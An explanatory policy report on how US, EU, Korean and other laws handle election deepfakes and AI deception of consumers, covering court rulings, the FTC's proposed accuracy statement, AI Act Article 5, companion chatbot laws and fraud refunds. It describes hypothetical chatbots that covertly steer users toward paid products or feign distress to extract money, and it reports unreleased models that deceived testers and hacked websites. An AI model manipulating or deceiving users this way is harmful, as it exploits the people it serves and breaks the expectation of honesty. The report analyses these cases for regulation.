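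In 2026, Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate in Wisconsin, sent the Republican congressman Derrick Van Orden a letter demanding that he stop using deepfake advertisements (Walker, 2026, *Dem Candidate Sends “Cease and Desist” Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads*). Such a letter has no legal force unless the sender goes to court. In Colorado, a deepfake advertisement of the state senator Cathy Kipp led to a court case, which CBS News describes as the first of its kind (*Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case*, 2026).

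Three candidates in Montana complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices after a political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. The commissioner began an investigation, but the committee sued and won.

### The reasoning in Kohls v. Bonta

The most detailed ruling on these laws is *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in which Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in August 2025. The law applied to people who distributed deceptive election content. Mendez first noted that it covered only certain subjects, such as candidates and voting machines. It also punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that made one look good, which he considered viewpoint discrimination.

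A law like this has to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. California tried to avoid the test by comparing AB 2839 to existing defamation and fraud law. Mendez rejected the comparison because AB 2839 covered videos that were only "reasonably likely" to cause harm and let anyone who received one sue.

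Mendez accepted that deepfakes endanger elections, citing the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, so California met the first half of the test. It failed the second half because it had not shown that narrower measures would be inadequate. Mendez suggested a law limited to false statements about when, where and how to vote, or one that only candidates who had suffered actual harm could use.

Mendez also mentioned fact-checking, including by X's chatbot Grok and through its Community Notes, which are corrections written by users. California's expert had argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. Grok's mistake about the genuine footage of Benjamin Netanyahu has since shown that it is an unreliable alternative.

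AB 2839 allowed parody with a disclaimer, but Mendez thought a compulsory label would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it.

The platform law, AB 2655, failed for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and Mendez ruled that it overrode the state's requirements. In January 2026, California asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reinstate AB 2655. X, the video platform Rumble, Kohls and others filed opposing briefs in March. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports their argument that California never proved such content had "deceived a single voter". This is hard to prove, even for researchers.

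### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Hawaii's Act 191 banned AI-made advertisements that would lead a reasonable viewer to believe someone had said or done something they had not, unless the advertisements carried a disclaimer. The ban applied from February of each election year until the general election. Videos had to show the disclaimer throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes one post that the law discouraged, an AI image of the governor with a sign reading "Satire and parody require labels". Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to take effect again.

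In July, Hawaii passed a replacement law that bans advertisements from using deepfakes of people without their consent. Consent is easier to check than whether a deepfake is likely to affect an election, but requiring it could restrict satire because few politicians would agree to be satirized.

Montana's law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). In September, a judge issued a preliminary injunction against it for much the same reasons as in California. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the order protects only the committee that sued and its treasurer, because a recent Supreme Court decision limits judges' power to block a law for everyone. Montana could therefore still enforce the law against other groups.

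Minnesota's 2023 ban on political deepfakes remains in force, but no court has upheld it against a free-speech challenge. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend it because Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator challenging it with Kohls, had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

X brought a separate case against the ban. In December 2025, a judge found that the company had not shown that the law threatened it. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that X amended its claim and the state has asked the judge to dismiss it again. The ban may be vulnerable if a court considers the free-speech question, because in 2014 the Eighth Circuit struck down an older Minnesota law against false claims about ballot questions.

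### Federal rules and the New Hampshire calls

Federal law does not regulate AI-generated political advertisements (*AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, 2026). In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission decided not to write new rules on AI. It said an existing ban on candidates fraudulently claiming to speak for their opponents applies whatever technology they use. That ban does not cover an ordinary supporter who posts a deepfake.

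Telephone calls are the main exception. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers generally need prior consent before using one to call mobile phones, though political callers have more freedom to call landlines. The rule is easier to defend in court because it depends on how a message is delivered, not on whether it is true. In 2020, the Supreme Court left the general ban on automated calls to mobile phones in place after political consultants challenged it.

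The FCC's ruling came too late for the New Hampshire calls, which went out two days before the January primary. That September, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising the number they came from, a charge that did not depend on the new ruling. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Both penalties came months after the vote, even though the culprit was known and the calls were unmistakably fake. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

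President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 may discourage states from passing more AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including ones that might force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and private plaintiffs, not the federal government, brought the cases in California, Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota. Congress could set a national standard. Axios reported in August that House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they regained power.

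### Europe's rules for advertisers and platforms

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label that identifies who paid for them and which election they concern, with further details such as the amount spent. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only with their explicit consent, and they may not build profiles from sensitive information such as ethnicity or political opinions.

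The regulation does not ban lies or deepfakes, and it does not cover opinions that people post in a personal capacity. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Their decision keeps out paid deepfakes that the companies recognise, but also honest advertisements from small parties that have few other ways to reach voters.

The Digital Services Act covers unpaid posts as well. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, or face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Act does not make false political content illegal. The European Commission supervises how platforms manage these risks, so it does not have to rule on each post.

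The most prominent election case concerns TikTok. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had come first. Eleven days later, the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had dealt properly with the risks from its recommendation system and political advertising. The investigation was still open a year later.

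In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Better archives and access to data would help outsiders investigate influence operations, though usually after the election.

### South Korea's ban

South Korea's law goes further than any of the American state laws that courts have struck down. Since January 2024, the country has banned realistic deepfakes used for election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about $35,000). The National Election Commission looks for violations itself and can demand that websites remove them. It found 129 in the first three weeks.

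The commission can therefore act much faster than a candidate who has to sue, but quick removal powers also make it easier to suppress satire. In February 2024, a separate South Korean regulator ordered platforms to block a video in which President Yoon Suk Yeol appeared to confess to ruining the country. Its maker had edited together parts of a real speech and originally presented the confession as fictional.

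### A fake video one week before the vote

Suppose that seven days before an election, an anonymous account posts a realistic but fake video of a candidate saying that pensioners are a burden and should lose their benefits.

| Approach | Who can act | How fast | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's ban | Prosecutors, the person shown or an injured candidate | Days at best for a court order, and much longer for a trial | A label gives no protection if the fake is realistic |
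| Montana's disclaimer law | A candidate, through a complaint to the commissioner | Nine days from one 2026 complaint to the commissioner's letter | Allowed with a label |
| California's blocked platform law | Users who report the video, and candidates who sue the platform | Up to 72 hours for removal | Exempt, but the platform must recognise it |
| EU political advertising regulation | National authorities and the platform, if the video is an advertisement | Up to 48 hours for the platform to deal with a complaint in the last month | Allowed, with the usual label if it is an advertisement |
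| Digital Services Act | The platform, under the Commission's supervision | Possibly hours, if the platform chooses to act | Depends largely on the platform's own rules |
| South Korea's ban | The election commission and the police | Possibly hours, on the commission's demand | Realistic fakes banned even with a label |

In Montana, the commissioner's letter would arrive two days after the election. A court in Minnesota could act sooner, but American judges are very reluctant to stop speech before a full hearing, and an order has little effect on an anonymous account abroad. The law Mendez suggests on false voting information would not apply, because the video does not mention voting. That law might cover a fake like the Irish video of Catherine Connolly's withdrawal.

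Platforms can act fastest, as Meta did when it removed the video of Connolly. But a rule that forces them to decide within hours would also help a candidate suppress a genuine recording. A candidate who really had insulted pensioners could report the video as a deepfake, and a platform facing penalties only for leaving fakes online would have good reason to remove it. The platform might not restore it until after the vote.

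Satire creates a similar problem because people disagree about what is obviously a joke. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that challenged the laws in both California and Hawaii, has had readers mistake its headlines for real news. A law that covers only realistic fakes does not apply to most cartoons, but it can still cover a convincing imitation that its intended audience knows is a joke.

### Chatbots that show no fake images

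A campaign could offer voters a chatbot that discloses that it is AI, shows no pictures and argues for its candidate. Deepfake laws generally wouldn't apply, because there is no faked recording of a real person. California's 2019 bot law covers only bots that mislead people about being artificial, and the FCC's rule covers only telephone calls.

European rules go somewhat further. The AI Act requires the chatbot to identify itself as AI, and the political advertising regulation could apply if a party pays a company to run the chatbot in a campaign. The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. From December 2027, these systems will be subject to duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. The duties probably would not cover a general-purpose chatbot that favours one party by accident, since nobody intended it to influence votes.

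A ban on persuasive chatbots would also stop rational persuasion, and a ban on their false claims would face the same constitutional objections as a ban on other political lies. A rule that campaigns must identify themselves as the sponsors of their chatbots has a better chance in American courts. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed companies to spend freely on political advertising but upheld rules requiring advertisers to disclose who is responsible for it.

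However, knowing the sponsor may not make voters much harder to persuade. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants knew that the chatbot came from a campaign, but it lost much of its influence only when they also saw its instructions. A law could require campaigns to publish such instructions, but American courts might object to forcing campaigns to reveal their strategy, and covert operators would ignore the law.

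## What protects consumers from AI deception?

American and European consumer laws apply to a chatbot's advice much as they do to a salesperson's. They work best when a company has hidden a fact that an investigator can check, such as a commission. They work less well when a chatbot's manipulation costs each person little money, or when the manipulator is a criminal abroad. Some countries make banks repay fraud victims, whether or not the criminal used AI.

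### The American tests for deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it includes a claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decisions. Free Press (2026), a media policy group, points out that the FTC does not have to show that the practice deceived any particular person. The agency also does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

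A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Small losses to many people can count as substantial injury, but emotional distress alone normally does not.

Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose chatbot to find the best travel insurance for her. The company that runs the chatbot has told it to favour an insurer that pays the company a commission. The chatbot recommends that insurer's policy as the best for her, although an equally good one costs $15 less.

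This is probably deceptive, because the recommendation implies that the chatbot compared policies on her behalf, and most people would want to know about the commission before buying. The FTC could demand the chatbot's instructions from the company as evidence.

A clear label beside a chatbot's recommendation might defeat a claim of deception even if it doesn't make the chatbot much less persuasive, as in the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

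The unfairness test could then help. If a million customers each overpaid by $15, the total injury would be $15 million. But the company could argue that customers could reasonably have avoided the loss, since they saw the label and could have compared prices elsewhere.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's quickest way to win refunds for customers. A company that hides commissions may therefore face little more than an order to stop, with fines only if it disobeys.

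The FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned companies' claims about what their products could do, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. PPC Land (2026) reports that the FTC cites that decision as evidence that it avoids burdening AI companies unnecessarily.

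### The FTC's proposal on steering

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The agency argues that AI companies have led people to expect the most accurate answers their systems can reasonably give, citing Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It concludes that a company is likely to deceive users if, without adequate disclosure, it steers its system towards a goal they neither chose nor expect.

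The FTC's main concern is political. Its best-known example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. But the law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that the FTC also lists profit as a possible motive and considers motive irrelevant. The proposal would therefore cover the insurance chatbot.

Ordinary mistakes caused by a model's technical limits would not count as deception, but a company could still deceive people about how often its system makes them. According to Spencer Fane (2026), another law firm, the FTC also does not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

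The proposal focuses on deliberate design choices. If a chatbot learned in training to favour expensive policies without anyone intending it, the FTC might have to rely on the ordinary deception test, which does not require intent.

Companies could avoid liability by telling users about the chatbot's other goal. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a notice buried in the terms of service, or a single notice that later marketing contradicts, might not be enough. Disclosing a chatbot's goal reduced persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

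### The dispute over state laws and free speech

The FTC also argues that federal law overrides any state law that requires an AI company to deceive its customers. It names Colorado's AI Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027 after legislators rewrote it in May 2026. Under that law, AI companies could be liable when customers use their products in ways that lead to discrimination. The FTC worries that a company might quietly alter accurate answers to avoid liability.

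This argument relies on implied preemption, a doctrine under which federal law can displace a conflicting state law even if Congress did not say so. The FTC's own disclosure option weakens the argument, because a company could satisfy both governments by adjusting its system to comply with Colorado's law and telling users it had done so. The FTC might reply that such changes are too hard to disclose fully. The law firm Steptoe says it is an open question whether courts will accept the preemption theory.

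Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on digital rights, want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that a language model has no neutral version to return to, because post-training always involves choices about how it should behave, so the FTC would have to decide which choices count as distortion. They compare this to a government agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer, and warn that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate or vaccines.

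The National Consumer Law Center disputes the FTC's position that correcting a biased AI system makes it less accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, it argues that this position contradicts more than a decade of research. For instance, if a hiring tool wrongly rates qualified women below men, correcting it makes its ratings more accurate.

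These objections are much stronger against policing political opinions than hidden commissions. An investigator can establish whether an insurer paid for a recommendation without ruling on disputed history. The three digital rights groups themselves accept that the FTC may police AI companies' marketing claims, billing and data practices.

The public comment period closed on 31 July. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance (BCLP, 2026). The FTC would still have to prove each case under Section 5.

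### Impersonation and the FTC's investigations

The FTC has stronger powers against impersonation. A rule in force since April 2024 prohibits posing as a business or government agency, and allows the FTC to seek refunds and penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. It would apply to a criminal who used a voice clone to pose as a bank's fraud department.

The 2024 rule does not cover someone who poses as a victim's grandson. That is already a crime, but the FTC cannot use the rule's penalties against it. In February 2024, the agency proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. It also suggested making companies liable for supplying a tool that they knew, or had reason to know, a customer would use for illegal impersonation.

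In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their products, including what they do to protect children. The FTC used its power to conduct general studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. These studies can take years to produce a report, according to Claims Journal (2025), but the agency can use what it learns to open investigations.

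A separate investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic began in the summer of 2026. In October, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands were more than 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

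The FTC's investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it may never cover hidden advertising or emotional manipulation. But the documents it demanded would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they knew, which is the basis of a deception case. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. They allege that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

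### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. To prove a breach, a regulator has to establish a manipulative technique, a distorted decision and significant harm. The table shows how these elements apply to the insurance chatbot and to a companion chatbot that pretends to be in distress to persuade a lonely man to hand over his savings.

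| Element | Insurance chatbot | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably met, because it presents a paid recommendation as impartial | Probably met, because it invents distress to put pressure on him |
| Behaviour distorted by appreciably weakening the ability to make an informed decision | Met for customers who would otherwise have bought another policy | Met if he would otherwise have kept the money |
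| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Doubtful, because each customer loses about €15 | Probably met |

The second element covers techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company could break the law without intending to distort anyone's decision. According to the Act's preamble, a regulator also need not prove that the company intended significant harm. The law could therefore cover a chatbot that learned to manipulate during training, although the company could argue that such a chatbot does not act "purposefully", as the first element requires.

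Financial and psychological harm can both count as significant. A million losses of €15, however, may be serious for society but trivial for each customer. A regulator could argue that such losses add up, because Article 5 also mentions harm to a "group of persons" and the European Commission's guidelines treat the scale of harm as relevant, but the Act does not settle the question. The American unfairness test, by contrast, expressly allows small losses to many people to count.

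Article 5 separately bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That ban, too, applies only if the system distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. An AI companion that used guilt to keep a lonely teenager talking for an extra minute would probably fall outside both bans.

### Europe's broader consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, covers more of these cases because it does not require significant harm, so it can apply to the €15 loss. It prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Hiding the commercial purpose of a recommendation can itself be a misleading omission.

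Some practices are always illegal, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to expire. Since 2022, these have also included showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertising or payments for a higher position. A court might apply the same rule to a chatbot's list of recommended policies.

The Directive may also apply where customers lose only time. The Commission's guidance treats the choice to keep using an online service as a decision that the law protects, so an AI companion that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye could be using an aggressive practice. In a 2024 case about bank loans, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that mental biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. That ruling could weaken a company's argument that an average consumer would simply close the app.

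The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. In a 2024 review of existing law, it estimated that harmful online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text before companies had any new duties. For now, regulators have to apply the 2005 rules to chatbots case by case.

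### Companion chatbot laws

American states have been quicker to regulate companion chatbots, partly in response to the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots heavily. Their laws differ in what they require and who can enforce them.

| State | Notices and breaks | Other protection | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, from January 2026 | An AI notice where users might otherwise believe they are talking to a person, and break reminders every three hours for known minors | Steps to prevent sexual content for minors, and a plan for responding to suicidal users | Injured users, for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
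| New York, from November 2025 | Regular AI notices for all users | A plan for responding to suicidal users | The state attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |
| Washington, from January 2027 | Regular AI notices, more frequent for minors | A ban on manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional attachment | The attorney general and injured users |

A companion app in New York could still plead with a user to stay if it gave the required notices. Most users of these apps already know they are talking to software, so a reminder is unlikely to remove the guilt of leaving. Washington's ban covers the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied, but it protects only minors, and their experiment included only adults.

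California's right to sue lets users act without waiting for a state official. They must still show an injury, which is easier after a medical emergency than after an unwanted conversation. Protecting minors also depends on knowing which users are minors. Companies can check ages, but this may require adults to hand over identity documents before discussing private matters with a chatbot.

Utah has a narrower law on mental health chatbots. Since 2025, companies have had to label advertisements in these conversations and may not use what someone confides to choose which ones to show. Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills for study in 2026. *AI Chatbots* (2026), the resulting report by the legislative commission JCOTS, includes the option of regulating design features instead of content. For example, limiting notifications that urge users to return would raise fewer free-speech problems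 than banning particular sentences.

### Making companies pay for fraud

Most consumer laws target the deceiver, which is little help when the deceiver is a criminal using a false name. Several governments have instead placed duties on the companies that carry scam messages or payments.

| Rules | Who must act or pay | When the victim gets money back |
|---|---|---|
| UK, from October 2024 | The victim's bank and the bank that received the money, in equal shares | In most cases, up to £85,000, unless the victim was grossly negligent |
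| Australia, law passed in February 2025 | Banks, telephone companies and digital platforms, once the government designates them | If a company failed in its duties to prevent or respond to scams |
| Singapore, from December 2024 | Banks first, then telephone companies | If a company failed in specified duties, and only for certain phishing scams |
| EU, political agreement in November 2025 | Banks, and platforms that fail to remove fraud they know about | If a criminal posed as the victim's bank, among other cases |

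The British rules cover people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer. In their first three months, banks returned 86% of the money lost in cases covered by the rules, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. In the United States, banks must generally refund electronic payments that a customer did not authorise, but not those that a criminal tricked the customer into authorising.

It is less clear whether the British rules prevent fraud. UK Finance, the banking industry's association, counted 20% fewer cases of this kind in 2024 than in 2023, but the rules covered only the last three months of that year. In the first half of 2025, cases fell 8% from a year earlier, while losses rose 12%. Banks may have stopped many small scams while criminals concentrated on larger ones, or the changes may be unrelated to the rules.

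Australia's scams framework has even less of a record. Reported losses there fell by about a quarter in 2024, but Parliament passed the law only in 2025. Earlier cooperation between the government, banks and telephone companies may have contributed to the fall. Victims must also prove more than under the British reimbursement rules, because they have to show that a company failed in its duties. But the Australian framework covers the platforms where many scams begin, which the British rules do not.

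None of these rules requires anyone to prove that a scammer used AI, which is an important advantage because victims often don't know. A bank can see that a customer who rarely spends more than £500 is about to send £20,000 to a new account, and it can delay the payment whether the voice on the telephone was real or cloned. If the bank has to pay for mistakes, it also has a reason to look for unusual transfers.

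Critics worry that guaranteed refunds will make customers careless, or that criminals will pose as victims to claim them. The British exception for gross negligence partly addresses the first problem. Criminals can also switch to payments outside the UK's rules, which cover transfers between British accounts but not payments abroad or in cryptocurrency. A victim of romance-baiting who moves money to their own cryptocurrency account and then sends it to a scammer may get nothing back.

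### What the laws still miss

Proving manipulation is difficult even with full access to a company's records. Salvi and colleagues could measure their chatbot's effect on shoppers as a group, but could not tell which shoppers would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. This is a serious problem for a customer suing alone, but less so for a regulator, which can rely on a difference between groups. Companies that test different versions of a chatbot may already have this evidence. If a model learned a bias by accident, investigators could run the comparison themselves.

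Consumer agencies such as the FTC can do little about offshore criminals, such as those running scam compounds in Myanmar. Prosecutors can sometimes seize the proceeds. In October 2025, the US Justice Department sought to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin that it linked to the head of a Cambodian business group. But such cases take years and seldom help someone who has just sent a payment. Duties on banks and platforms are more practical because those companies have offices, licences and assets that a government can reach.

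The law is weakest where manipulation harms someone's autonomy but not their finances. A user who stays in a conversation out of guilt may lose only a minute, and American unfairness law normally gives little weight to the guilt itself. Europe's unfair practices law comes closest to covering adults in this position, but the argument that it applies depends on official guidance that courts may not follow.

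A ban on specific practices, such as a chatbot feigning distress when a user tries to leave, would be easier to enforce than a general ban on emotional appeals. A general ban would also cover charity advertisements and ordinary expressions of regret. Washington has chosen to ban specific practices for children, and the same approach would work for adults, because an inspector can check for violations by saying goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times and reading the replies.
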